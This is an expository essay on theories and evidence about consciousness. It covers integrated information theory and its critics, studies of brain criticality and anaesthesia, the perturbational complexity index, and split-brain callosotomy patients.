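Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to heat. Matter at −272.15°C, one degree above absolute zero, still contains some heat, although for practical purposes it is as cold as anything gets. Similarly, they think there may be a "practical threshold" of Φ below which people report feeling nothing. Some small complex in a sleeping brain probably keeps its Φ above zero all night. On this view, someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and reports no experience is slightly wrong, or at least her main complex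 had shrunk to almost nothing.

IIT therefore contradicts the claim that the amount of consciousness jumps, at least in its usual form, in which a moderately complicated system has no sentience and a slightly more complicated one does. IIT's only threshold is between zero integrated information and any amount above zero. A network in which signals only flow forwards has zero integrated information, however large it is.

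### When two minds become one

Exclusion does produce a sudden change in the borders of a conscious system. Tononi and Koch give the example of the 200 million fibres that join the two halves of the brain. They predict that if traffic through these fibres gradually declined, a minimal further change would at some point split a single experience into two. The split would happen when the integrated information of the whole brain fell below that of each half.

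The same reasoning applies in reverse if a surgeon joins two people's brains with more and more fibres. Suppose each brain has a system φ of 10, and each new fibre raises the system φ of the joined pair by 0.001. (These numbers are invented, and real fibres would not all contribute equally.) At 1,000 fibres, the pair has a system φ of 1, and there are two minds that influence each other, as when two people talk. At 9,999 fibres, the pair's system φ is 9.999, and there are still two minds. The 10,001st fibre raises it to 10.001. The joined brains are now the complex, so both original minds cease to exist and a single new one replaces them.

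If the two brains had different values of integrated information, the pair's value would have to exceed the higher one. The system with the highest value could also be a region on both sides of the bridge rather than the two whole brains, with the remaining tissue forming smaller complexes.

Nothing else about the joined brains has to change abruptly then. The traffic between them rises by one part in 10,000, and an observer might notice no difference in how either body behaves. IIT's threshold is therefore quite unlike a percolation threshold, where an observer can watch the largest cluster grow.

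Whether the amount of consciousness also jumps depends on the version of the theory. In the 2015 version, a single quantity determined both a mind's borders and its amount of consciousness, so the new mind would begin with about as much consciousness as each of the old ones had. IIT 4.0 uses system φ for the borders and Φ for the amount. Two of the networks that Albantakis and colleagues analysed have the same system φ of 2, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. If the joined brains had only slightly more system φ than the separate ones, their Φ could still be far larger or smaller.

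### A mind that ends because of something outside it

Many people find this hard to believe, because a mind could end without anything going wrong inside it. In one of the six-unit networks, four units form a complex with a system φ of 0.27, while all six together have only 0.15. If changing only the other two units raised the value for all six above 0.27, the four-unit mind would vanish, even if its own units were working as before. That is difficult to reconcile with the axiom that an experience exists for itself.

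Defenders of exclusion reply that the alternative is worse. A brain missing any one of its neurons is still a highly integrated system, so if every integrated system were conscious, your head would contain billions of almost identical minds. Tononi and Koch appeal to Occam's razor, and add that treating overlapping systems as separate would count the effects of the same neuron many times. Albantakis and colleagues state the general principle that "what exists is what exists the most".

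According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, IIT's principle, taken literally, implies that systems without maximal integrated information, which would include your liver, exist at best only from the perspective of some other conscious being.

The reply gives a good reason to want some rule about overlapping systems, but not this rule in particular. Under the axiom, each experience has definite borders. Two overlapping systems could each have such an experience, just as two overlapping circles each have a definite edge. The sudden merger also depends entirely on the exclusion rule. Without it, a faint joint mind would appear alongside the original two as soon as the fibres carried signals in both directions, and would then grow. The sudden merger is therefore only as credible as exclusion, for which there is no direct evidence.

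### Aaronson's grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed IIT's claim that integrated information is sufficient for consciousness. He showed that, under IIT's mathematics, a suitable arrangement of simple logic gates would be conscious even while doing nothing, and with enough gates would be far more conscious than any human. He thought this refuted the theory, because any acceptable account of consciousness should imply that such a device is not conscious.

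Square grids show why simple arrangements can score so highly. Splitting a grid of 100 by 100 units down the middle severs about 100 links, while splitting a grid of a million by a million severs about a million, so the split does more damage as the grid grows. A ring of any size can be split with two cuts, and Albantakis and colleagues note that adding units to their ring would not increase its system φ. Φ can grow much faster than system φ because it includes relations among distinctions. Six units allow at most 63 distinctions, but about nine billion billion relations are possible among those.

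Tononi accepted the result and argued that an even simpler grid would be conscious too. He saw this as a strength of the theory, because large parts of the cortex, especially at the back of the brain, have a grid-like arrangement. He also accepts that the grid would be conscious while its gates are idle. In IIT, a silent neuron that is able to fire still contributes to experience, because its silence constrains what came before and what will come next, whereas a neuron that a drug has disabled contributes nothing. Tononi and Koch therefore predict that a nearly silent cortex could support an experience, perhaps like the contentless awareness that some meditators describe.

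This is consistent, but the appeal to the cortex gives it little support. We know that people with working cortices are conscious because they tell us so, but those people also have bodies, memories, drives and the rest of a brain, so their reports can't show that the grid alone would be enough. Aaronson's argument also relies on an intuition, that a sheet of idle gates feels nothing, and intuitions about strange systems could be wrong. But most of the reason to believe IIT is how well it matches judgements about familiar cases, such as sleep and the cerebellum, so it is a bit awkward for its defenders to dismiss a judgement that most people would make with equal confidence.

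### Unfolding a network

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog raised a different objection, known as the unfolding argument. A network of 100 units with plenty of feedback that runs for 1,000 steps can be copied as a chain of 1,000 layers, each with 100 units. The first layer computes what the original does at step one and passes the result to the second layer, which computes step two, and so on. The new network has 100,000 units and no feedback. For any task that takes up to 1,000 steps, the two networks produce the same outputs, yet according to IIT the first may be richly conscious and the second is not conscious at all.

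Scientists judge whether someone is conscious by what she says or does. The two networks produce the same outputs, so no experiment that relies on behavior could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. Doerig and his colleagues concluded that IIT is false if the unfolded network is conscious, and that otherwise it can't be tested scientifically.

Supporters of IIT had already accepted the premise. Tononi and Koch wrote in 2015 that a network without feedback could in principle pass for human while being a "perfect" zombie. The three-unit networks with Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64 illustrate the same point, since both count eight coins before opening a tollgate. A third network does the same job and passes through an equivalent cycle of states, but its system φ is zero and it splits into three tiny complexes.

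They answer that scientists should first test the theory in healthy adults, whose reports they can trust, and then extend it to cases where they can't rely on reports. Much of science works this way. Physicists have good reasons for what they say about the centre of the Sun, for example, though nobody has been there. Scientists can still test whether human consciousness fades when feedback between brain areas fails, but the unfolding argument shows that such tests can't distinguish IIT from the view that consciousness depends on something else that human brains lose at the same time, such as certain functions. This is a problem for any theory that ties sentience to wiring instead of behaviour, including the dynamic core hypothesis, which relies on reentry.

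The argument has little bearing on agency. Within the time limit, the unfolded network would pursue the same goals as the original and get around the same obstacles, so if agency is a matter of behaviour, both networks have it. Feedback may still be common among agents because it is efficient. Tononi and Koch cite simulations in which simple creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to get through mazes, and the better-adapted ones had more integrated information. They suggest that integrated networks can fit more functions into a limited number of units than segregated networks can.

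### The 2025 test

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* two years after the release of preliminary results. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Supporters of IIT helped design the test, and they agreed in advance with supporters of the rival theory on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

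The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and imitation letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. To test three predictions, the researchers recorded their brain activity with MRI scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull.

Supporters of IIT correctly expected information about what people saw to be most readable at the back of the brain. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using signals from electrodes there, compared with about 70% using signals from prefrontal electrodes. Adding the prefrontal signals to the posterior ones did not improve accuracy. However, the two sides had agreed that this was not a critical test of IIT.

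Supporters of integrated information theory also predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did. This was partly right. Information about the category of the image persisted, but information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, and only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes recorded activity that tracked the image's duration. The workspace theory did worse. Its supporters predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded that pattern.

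The third prediction bears most directly on interconnection. IIT's supporters expected areas that respond to faces or objects to stay synchronised with early visual areas, at a fast rhythm, for as long as the person saw the image. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony at slower rhythms, and most of it was a by-product of the brain's initial response to the image. They concluded that the missing synchrony contradicts the claim that network connectivity specifies consciousness.

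That is a setback for IIT, but a smaller one than it sounds. Synchrony is a form of functional connectivity, whereas IIT is about causal connections, and nobody in the study calculated Φ. Electrode coverage was also thin. For a second measure of connectivity between these posterior areas, the researchers had suitable electrodes in only four patients for each type of image, although magnetic recordings from 65 people didn't show sustained connections either. Because participants could see all the images clearly, the study did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could abandon a failed prediction about the brain and keep the mathematics. But that also means a successful prediction would have done little to confirm the mathematics.

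Koch was more positive about the preliminary results, saying in an interview for Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024) that two of the three experiments clearly favoured the back of the brain over the front. This is a defensible summary of where the evidence pointed, but it leaves out the failed prediction about connectivity. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* is more cautious, reporting that neither theory's central prediction held up fully and that the researchers declined to name a winner.

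### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, a few months after the preliminary results came out, 124 researchers signed a letter that called IIT pseudoscience. Many of them argued in a *Nature Neuroscience* commentary in March 2025 that the theory's core ideas lack empirical support and are metaphysical. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal, listing 16 peer-reviewed studies that they regard as tests of those ideas. Koch had already told *Nautilus* that the claim that IIT is untestable was "just baloney". The field as a whole seems less certain than either side. In a survey of authors who had published on theories of consciousness, 8% agreed fully with the letter and 20% did not agree at all, but only 60 people responded.

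Integrated information theory shouldn't be called pseudoscience, because its supporters wrote down predictions, let other people test them and saw one fail. But its critics are right that the evidence, which comes from studies of brains, doesn't extend to its boldest claims. No experiment so far bears on whether an idle grid has experiences or whether two minds would merge if one more fibre connected them, and it is hard to think of one that could.

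*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Koch and Tononi, describes a plan for further tests comparing the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments could in principle test one of IIT's stranger predictions, that disabling neurons that were already silent would change an experience. Most other theories would predict no difference, because the brain's activity could look the same before and after. The experimenters would still need a way for the animals to show that they had noticed a change.

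## What happens in brains when coupling falls and returns

A person given an anaesthetic can lose and regain consciousness within an hour while the brain's wiring stays the same. If interconnection explains the difference, the change must be in coupling, which is how strongly activity in one part of the brain affects activity in another. Researchers can set coupling to any value in a simulation, but in volunteers they can only give a drug and infer the coupling from recordings.

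### Activity that only just sustains itself

*The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (Tagliazucchi, 2017) simulates the cortex as 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimetres each, using a map of nerve fibres from brain scans of five men. At each step, a region is inactive, active or refractory (temporarily unable to become active). An inactive region becomes active if the combined weight of its connections from active regions exceeds a threshold, T. An active region always becomes refractory at the next step. It then has a one in ten chance per step of becoming inactive again, so it stays refractory for about ten steps on average.

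The wiring stays fixed while T varies. A high T means weak coupling, because a region needs a lot of input to become active. Activity that starts in one region then soon dies out. When T is very low, activity spreads almost everywhere, and most regions are either active or recovering. When T is about 0.045, activity that starts in the visual or auditory areas barely sustains itself.

The reasoning behind this critical point is much like that for the giant component. *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness* (Walter and Hinterberger, 2022) describes the point using the branching parameter, which is the number of events in one short interval divided by the number in the interval before. The critical value of this parameter is again 1.

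Tagliazucchi wanted to know where integrated information would be highest. Calculating even a simplified Φ for the whole model was infeasible because there are about 10^300 ways to split 998 regions into two groups. Instead, he sorted the regions into six tightly connected modules, averaged the activity in each, and tried all 31 ways of splitting the modules into two groups. For each split, he calculated the "whole minus sum" measure over three steps. The information lost at the weakest split peaked close to the critical T, wherever the activity had started. The information that regions shared about one another also peaked there for almost every starting point.

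That measure can go wrong when parts carry the same information, and each module averages over more than 160 regions, so we can infer little from the result about what Φ would be in a real cortex. It does show that a network can become more or less integrated, by this measure, without gaining or losing connections.

### Why the middle scores highest

Kim and Lee (2019), in *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, found a similar peak in a model whose control parameter is coupling strength itself. The model has 78 cortical regions, wired according to scans of 80 young adults. Each region oscillates about ten times a second and tends to drift into step with the regions connected to it. If each region's place in its cycle is drawn as a clock hand of length 1, the order parameter is the length of the average of all the hands. It is 1 when they all point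 the same way and close to 0 when they are spread evenly.

As Kim and Lee increased the coupling, the order parameter rose steadily, but their estimate of Φ rose and then fell, peaking at about the coupling where synchrony fluctuated most. When all the regions are in step, any one region's past predicts the future about as well as all their pasts together, so cutting the network in two loses almost no predictive information. When the regions don't influence one another, each region's past predicts only its own future, so the cut again loses nothing. At intermediate coupling, the regions influence one another but remain different enough for that influence to carry information.

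Differences in wiring also mattered most at the critical coupling, where regions with many connections were more synchronised with the rest of the network than regions with few (r = 0.57). This relationship largely disappeared at stronger and weaker couplings, where the regions behaved much alike despite their different wiring. Kim and Lee think the differences at the critical coupling let information flow from some regions to others, but acknowledge they haven't shown exactly how this would produce a high Φ.

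Not every version of the measure shows a peak. In *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020) used the Ising model, a standard model of magnets in which each unit points up or down and tends to align with the others, while heat disrupts the alignment. They simulated 159 networks with random connection strengths at 200 temperatures. Each network had five units, few enough to calculate Φ as IIT defined it in 2014. The paper's title somewhat overstates its result. On average, Φ was high at low temperatures and fell as the networks warmed, much as magnetisation does, while the size of Φ's fluctuations peaked near the critical temperature.

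The disagreement probably arises because the first two models' scores come from records of activity. A network stuck in one state produces a record with nothing to predict, so it scores zero. IIT's own measure, Φ, depends on what a network would do from every possible state, and a cold network would respond very reliably even if it hardly ever changes. Menesse and Torres (2023), in *Information dynamics of in silico EEG Brain Waves*, found a peak in integrated information at the start of a continuous transition in a simulated network of neurons, but they too calculated it from recorded activity. The evidence for a peak at criticality is therefore stronger for these substitute measures than for Φ itself.

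### Seizures

Generalised seizures are the best-known evidence that a brain can be too synchronised for consciousness. In an absence seizure, a child may stop mid-sentence, stare for ten seconds and then carry on without noticing the gap. Electrodes on her scalp record large waves, about three a second, on both sides of the head at once. In a tonic-clonic seizure, the person collapses and convulses. Functional connectivity as researchers usually measure it can be much higher during these seizures than in normal waking life, yet awareness is lost, so more of this kind of connectivity does not always mean more consciousness.

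A defender of "more is better" can reply that synchrony isn't the same as causal connection. The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, may be driving the regions that pulse together, and neurons may be less able than usual to respond to their neighbours during a seizure. Seizures can also disrupt the brainstem systems that keep people awake, so the synchrony may not be what removes awareness.

These points are reasonable, so seizures don't prove the peak claim. But the defender has to say what kind of connection a seizure reduces, and can no longer use high functional connectivity as evidence of consciousness in other systems.

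### Anaesthesia as a loss of connections

*Percolation Model of Sensory Transmission and Loss of Consciousness Under General Anesthesia* (Zhou, Mowrey and colleagues, 2015) models anaesthesia as a fall in the share of working connections. Signals enter the network at a node that represents the thalamus and spread through several layers to output nodes that represent the cortex. Each connection transmits with probability p, and the program repeatedly picks at random which connections are open. Lowering p represents deeper anaesthesia.

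As p falls, the output becomes slower and larger, as EEG recordings do in anaesthetised patients. When p is about 0.2, short bursts alternate with silence, as they do under very deep anaesthesia. At zero the output is flat. The sharpest change comes near 0.3. Zhou and colleagues fed a greyscale picture into the network, and a recognisable version of it appeared at the output nodes between p = 0.30 and p = 0.32.

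At that point, a direct route of four connections is open only 0.3^4, or 0.8%, of the time. Signals get through partly because the program redraws the connections so often. So a network can carry information at a much lower density of open connections than a snapshot would suggest.

The study used a simulation and had no participants. Its model reproduced four known features of EEG under anaesthesia, which is impressive given how simple it is, but one of them, a shift of slow waves towards the front of the head, appeared only when the researchers made feedback connections stronger than forward ones. They call it "tempting to speculate" that a single connectivity parameter also governs consciousness. This is speculative because their stand-in for consciousness is whether a picture gets from one end of a network to the other, and even a telephone line can carry a signal from end to end.

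### Twelve volunteers on propofol

In *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics* (2015), Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues looked for signs of criticality in volunteers under propofol, a common anaesthetic. They used MRI scans of 20 healthy people aged 18 to 31, taken while they were awake, sedated but still able to respond, unresponsive, and awake again. They excluded eight people who had moved their heads too much, leaving 12.

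A system near a critical point recovers slowly from disturbances, so its present activity helps to predict its activity much later. The Hurst exponent measures this kind of memory. It is 0.5 for a signal with none and higher for a signal with some. In the grey matter it was typically above 0.65, and it fell when the volunteers lost consciousness, most clearly in the thalamus and the frontal cortex. In much the same regions, functional connectivity matched the anatomical wiring less closely. It also passed through a narrower range of patterns. Light sedation had no significant effect, which suggests that the drug's presence alone does not explain the changes.

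We would expect all of this if the brain had moved away from a critical point. But an earlier study found that functional connectivity resembled the wiring more often in anaesthetised monkeys than in awake ones. Tagliazucchi and colleagues reply that the monkey study used brief snapshots of the whole brain, while they averaged over minutes and found the effect only in certain regions. They may well be right, but a sign of criticality is hard to rely on if it can reverse with the length of the recording.

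Monti, Lutkenhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Change of Global and Local Information Processing*, had already analysed scans from almost certainly the same 12 people, so the two studies shouldn't count as independent evidence. Monti's team divided the brain into 194 regions and measured the correlation between every pair. They also calculated the network's clustering (how often two neighbours of a region are neighbours of each other) and its path length (the average distance between two regions along its edges).

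| State | Median correlation | Clustering | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.23 | normal | normal |
| Sedated | 0.22 | normal | normal |
| Unconscious | 0.11 | raised | raised |
| Recovered | 0.19 | raised | normal |

Clustering stayed high after the volunteers woke up, so it can't distinguish the unconscious brain from the conscious one. Path length rose when consciousness was absent and returned to normal afterwards. Monti and colleagues conclude that unconsciousness involves a change in the quality of information processing, not only the strength of connections. Since they compared networks with equal numbers of edges, the longer paths reflect a different arrangement of connections. However, the median correlation also halved, so we can't tell from this study which of the two changes mattered.

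During unconsciousness, propofol weakened correlations between nearby brain regions about as much as those between distant ones. This is some evidence against the popular idea that anaesthesia works mainly by breaking long-range connections.

### A giant component that forms as people stop responding

The clearest evidence of an abrupt change comes from *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* (Pullon, Warnaby and Sleigh, 2022), which reanalysed EEG recordings from 16 volunteers. The volunteers received slowly increasing amounts of propofol for 40 minutes, up to an estimated concentration of 4 micrograms per millilitre in the brain. Every 15 seconds they heard or saw a word and had to press a button. The nodes of the network were 31 electrodes, and an edge joined two of them when the coupling between their signals was strong for that person.

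The main measure was global efficiency, which is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of 1 divided by the number of steps between them. It is 1 if every node is joined directly to every other and 0 if there are no edges. For five towns along a single road, four pairs are one step apart, three pairs are two steps apart, two pairs are three steps apart and one pair is four steps apart, so the efficiency is (4 + 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/4) / 10, or 0.64.

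Around the time the volunteers stopped responding, the networks changed sharply as the anaesthetic concentration rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 micrograms per millilitre. Network efficiency fell from 0.64 to 0.29 when measured from the slow waxing and waning of 2 Hz waves. It rose from 0.30 to 0.72 when measured from the timing of individual 10 Hz waves, with about two thirds of the increase coming near the loss of responsiveness and the rest as the anaesthesia deepened. Whether the brain became more or less connected therefore depends on the frequency and timescale measured.

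Pullon and colleagues say that propofol creates a giant component of 10 Hz activity, which begins at the front of the brain and spreads backwards. This counts against the claim that sentience begins when a giant component forms, because here one forms as people stop responding. The results fit the peak claim better. The study's measure of complexity is low for both perfect order and pure randomness. It fell from 0.44 to 0.23 in the 10 Hz network, which had become too uniform, and from 0.73 to 0.40 in the 2 Hz network, which had become too fragmented.

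Their explanation is also the opposite of Zhou and colleagues'. They think propofol increases inhibition, which synchronises small groups of neurons and so strengthens local coupling, pushing the whole network past a critical point. Tagliazucchi and colleagues likewise suggest that activity may spread too easily under propofol and leave large parts of the cortex unable to respond. In the percolation model, by contrast, anaesthesia removes connections. So the researchers who think of anaesthesia as a phase transition don't yet agree whether it involves too little coupling or too much.

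### Going under and coming back

Pure water can stay liquid several degrees below 0°C, but ice melts at 0°C. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. In anaesthesia, it would mean people lose consciousness at one drug concentration and regain it only at a lower one. Pullon and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study and clinical research that both found such a gap.

Part of the gap may come from the way researchers estimate concentrations. Drugs take time to pass between the blood and the brain, so the concentration in the brain lags behind the concentration in the blood. A patient could lose consciousness at a higher blood concentration than the one at which they regain it, even if the brain concentration is the same both times. Researchers correct for the delay with a mathematical model, and an error in the model could create a gap or hide one.

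Animal experiments suggest that the delay doesn't fully explain the gap. In 2010 Eliot Friedman, Max Kelz and their colleagues reported a gap in mice and fruit flies, which they called neural inertia, and found that certain mutations in flies altered it. A slow exchange between blood and brain would not easily explain the effect of those mutations.

Hysteresis normally accompanies abrupt transitions like freezing rather than continuous ones like magnetisation. Pullon and colleagues count hysteresis as evidence for a phase transition, but the model they use to interpret their results has a continuous transition and, in its basic form, shows no hysteresis. The hysteresis and the model can be reconciled only if the real transition is more abrupt than the model's, or if the drug level changed too fast for the brain to settle.

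If the gap is real, there is also no single threshold. At a drug concentration within the gap, someone going under would still be awake, while someone coming back would still be unconscious. Whether a person was conscious would therefore depend on their previous state as well as the concentration.

### Testing the brain with a magnetic pulse

Most of the studies so far relied on watching the brain's spontaneous activity. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) comes from disturbing it, which makes it better evidence about causal connections. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and their colleagues introduced it in 2013. The procedure has five steps:

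1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which triggers activity in a small patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this a hundred times or more, record each response with an EEG cap and average the recordings.
2. From the signals on the scalp, a computer estimates the activity at many points on the cortex.
3. For each point and each moment in roughly the first third of a second, the computer enters a 1 in a table if the activity differs significantly from its level before the pulse, and a 0 otherwise.
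4. A compression algorithm, like those that shrink computer files, measures how many distinct patterns the table contains.
5. The researchers divide the result by the value they would expect from a random table with the same proportion of ones, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

The table compresses well if the pulse affects only the area under the coil, because nearly every row is zeros, or if the whole cortex responds with the same simple wave. A response scores high only if it spreads widely and differs from place to place, so the index tests for integration and variety together, as Tononi and Edelman's dynamic core requires.

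To find a cutoff, Silvia Casarotto and her colleagues tested 150 people who could say, then or later, whether they had been conscious. The researchers counted people as conscious when they were awake, dreaming or under ketamine (which leaves people unresponsive but often with vivid experiences), and as unconscious when they were under other anaesthetics or were asleep and reported no experience on waking. Using each person's highest score in each state, the researchers found that a cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups without error.

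The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit these same people. Even with a cutoff fixed in advance, no errors in 150 people would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. A harder test involved 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show faint but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The index correctly classed 36 of them (95%) as conscious.

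It also gave high scores to 9 of 43 patients who showed no behavioural signs of awareness. These scores could be false alarms, or the patients could be conscious but unable to show it. There is no independent way to tell which, so the error rate is unknown for the patients in whom it matters most.

The cutoff of 0.31 isn't evidence of a sharp threshold for consciousness either. A height can separate every adult in a town from every toddler even though people grow gradually. To find out whether consciousness changes abruptly, researchers would need to measure it independently of the score in people who score close to the cutoff.

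Criticality might explain why the index works. Tagliazucchi and colleagues activated 60% of the regions in their model at once and timed how long the disturbance lasted. It lasted longest near the critical point and faded quickly on either side. In 2024, Charlotte Maschke and colleagues reported that measures of criticality from ordinary EEG, with no magnetic pulse, could predict people's PCI under different anaesthetics. But they tested only a small group, and the two measures could be related just because the drugs affect both.

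### Becoming conscious of one thing

Global neuronal workspace theory includes a threshold of a different kind, called ignition. Suppose a digit appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. The viewer's visual areas respond whether or not she notices it. According to the theory, she sees it consciously only if the response is strong enough to set off activity across a network of distant regions, which then keep one another active. The information is then available for memory, speech and planning. A slightly weaker response fades. Walter and Hinterberger add that, on this theory, ignition can also occur without a stimulus.

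A viewer who misses the digit is still conscious and can still see the screen. Ignition therefore explains how a particular content becomes conscious in someone already awake. A sharp threshold for ignition wouldn't show that the ability to have experiences also begins sharply. The thresholds are related, though, because deep anaesthesia may prevent any content from igniting.

Tagliazucchi's model makes it easy to confuse missing a stimulus with losing consciousness. He interprets T as combining the strength of the stimulus with how readily the brain passes activity on. Raising T could represent a fainter digit shown to an alert viewer, or a bright digit shown to a viewer under anaesthesia. Activity dies out before it spreads in both cases, but the alert viewer simply misses the digit, while the anaesthetised viewer may be experiencing nothing.

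The model is more useful for studying competition between stimuli. When Tagliazucchi started activity from two places at once, only one of the two could sustain itself, which resembles what happens when people see a different picture with each eye and are aware of only one at a time. When he activated the same region twice, the second activation usually failed if it came soon after the first, because too many regions were still active or recovering. He compares this to backward masking, although that term normally refers to a later image hiding an earlier one, the reverse of what happens in his model.

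The evidence for ignition in real brains is also mixed, because the 2025 test of rival theories did not find the pair of prefrontal bursts that supporters of the workspace theory had predicted.

### Correlation, cause and criticality

Anaesthetics change many things at once, including arousal, memory and breathing, so a network change that accompanies unconsciousness may be its cause, its effect or a separate effect of the drug. Pullon and colleagues observed that people stopped responding either just before the large-scale transition or at the same moment. If they stopped before it, the transition can't have been the cause. The measurements are too coarse to show which happened, since the word task ran every 15 seconds and some connectivity measures covered several minutes. Monti and colleagues also leave open whether longer paths cause unconsciousness or result from it.

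Another problem is that these studies counted volunteers as unconscious when they stopped obeying instructions or pressing a button, which is strictly a loss of agency. In their own EEG study of only seven volunteers, Kim and Lee found that estimated Φ and criticality both fell when people breathing the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane stopped squeezing a hand on request. They point out that unresponsive people are not always unconscious, and that their research group had found a person under propofol who could not move but whose brain activity suggested she was trying to follow instructions. PCI partly avoids this problem because its cutoff takes account of what people said afterwards, although people can forget an experience before anyone asks about it.

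Evidence from drugs alone is thus compatible with several views about criticality. Chialvo argues that no brain could work at either extreme of order or disorder. In their propofol study, he and Tagliazucchi suggest that critical dynamics could be necessary for conscious content. They may still not be sufficient. In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded cascades of activity in slices of rat cortex kept alive in a dish. The cascades came in every size up to the limit of the electrode grid, and larger ones were rarer in the regular way physicists expect near a critical point. Later experiments found the same pattern in cats under anaesthesia. If these systems were critical, and a slice of rat cortex in a dish has no experiences, then criticality is not sufficient for consciousness.

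The same findings weaken the case for necessity, because they suggest that this sign of criticality can survive anaesthesia. A supporter can correctly answer that such patterns don't prove that a brain is critical, but this applies to awake brains too. Walter and Hinterberger note that modular networks can produce the patterns without being critical.

Researchers also use the word "critical" for different measurements. Of the 71 publications in Walter and Hinterberger's review, only 16 reported human data, and the ten studies that used EEG or MEG relied on half a dozen different measures. Pullon and colleagues place the waking brain slightly to one side of the critical point, in a broad region with similar properties. Unless researchers specify how close to that point a conscious brain has to be, almost any result could count as close enough.

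In a 2025 review, Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew argued that criticality is a set point to which healthy brains keep returning. Hengen's group had earlier reported that the cortex of rats drifts away from criticality over hours of wakefulness and that sleep restores criticality. A tired rat is presumably still conscious, so at least small departures from the critical point don't abolish consciousness. Other studies have reported that signs of criticality are lost in deep sleep, as expected if criticality is necessary for consciousness, but they used different measures and timescales.

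The necessity claim could be tested directly by restoring critical activity in an anaesthetised person without removing the drug. If the person stayed unconscious, critical activity could still be necessary for consciousness, but its loss could not fully explain anaesthesia. If the person woke up, that would be evidence that critical activity plays a causal role, provided the intervention had changed little else. In the closest experiments so far, researchers roused anaesthetised monkeys by electrically stimulating the thalamus, without lowering the drug level. But the stimulation affected both arousal and connectivity, so the experiments can't show which change woke the monkeys.

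## How much wiring it takes to unite two hemispheres

In a rare operation called a callosotomy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the broad band of fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading in people whose epilepsy resists other treatment. Anaesthetics, by contrast, change the signals between brain regions but leave the fibres in place. Callosotomy patients can say afterwards what they see and feel, so they provide the best evidence available on how much wiring two hemispheres need to work as one.

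The neuroscientist Michael Miller, who studies split-brain patients, estimates that the corpus callosum has about 250 million fibres (Fernandez, *New findings in split-brain science*, 2025). Other estimates range from 170 million (*The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex*) to 800 million (Marcantoni, Piccolantonio and colleagues, *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, 2024).

Each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere produces speech. In a classic test, an experimenter flashes the word "hot" to the left of a patient's gaze and "dog" to the right. If the patient's corpus callosum has been completely cut, he says he saw "dog", the only word that reached his speaking hemisphere, while his left hand draws a fire, and he never reports the combined "hot dog" (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues,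 2025, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*). Neurologists call this kind of failure the disconnection syndrome.

A complete callosotomy spares several smaller connections between the hemispheres, including the anterior commissure and pathways deeper in the brain. In percolation terms, a single edge is enough to merge two clusters into one component, so these patients' brains are still connected networks. If there is a threshold here, it depends on how much signal those connections carry and which areas they join.

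### Three complete cuts and one incomplete one

Bekir and colleagues tested four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole callosum in three of them, NR, TJ and LJ. The fourth, BT, had his operation at 22. His surgeon also meant to cut the whole callosum, but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres in the splenium, at the very back.

According to the standard map of the callosum, fibres at the back join the visual areas and fibres further forward serve touch and other functions. The researchers therefore predicted that BT would integrate only vision. They compared trials that one hemisphere could handle alone with "crossed" trials, which needed both. A patient counted as disconnected on a task if they beat chance on the single-hemisphere trials but not on the crossed ones. The table gives the scores on crossed trials.

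| Crossed task | Chance | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are showing on the left | 20% | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Say whether left and right show the same number | 50% | 9/10 | 4/10 | – | 2/4 |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 20–25% | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 20% | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Copy a pattern with blocks, right hand | unclear | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/2 | – |
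| Make a gesture on spoken command, left hand | unclear | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 |

BT showed no disconnection on any task. The touch results are the most impressive, because the researchers expected him to fail those tasks, as all three patients with complete cuts did. TJ located all 26 touches when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 of 30 when she had to use the other. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing.

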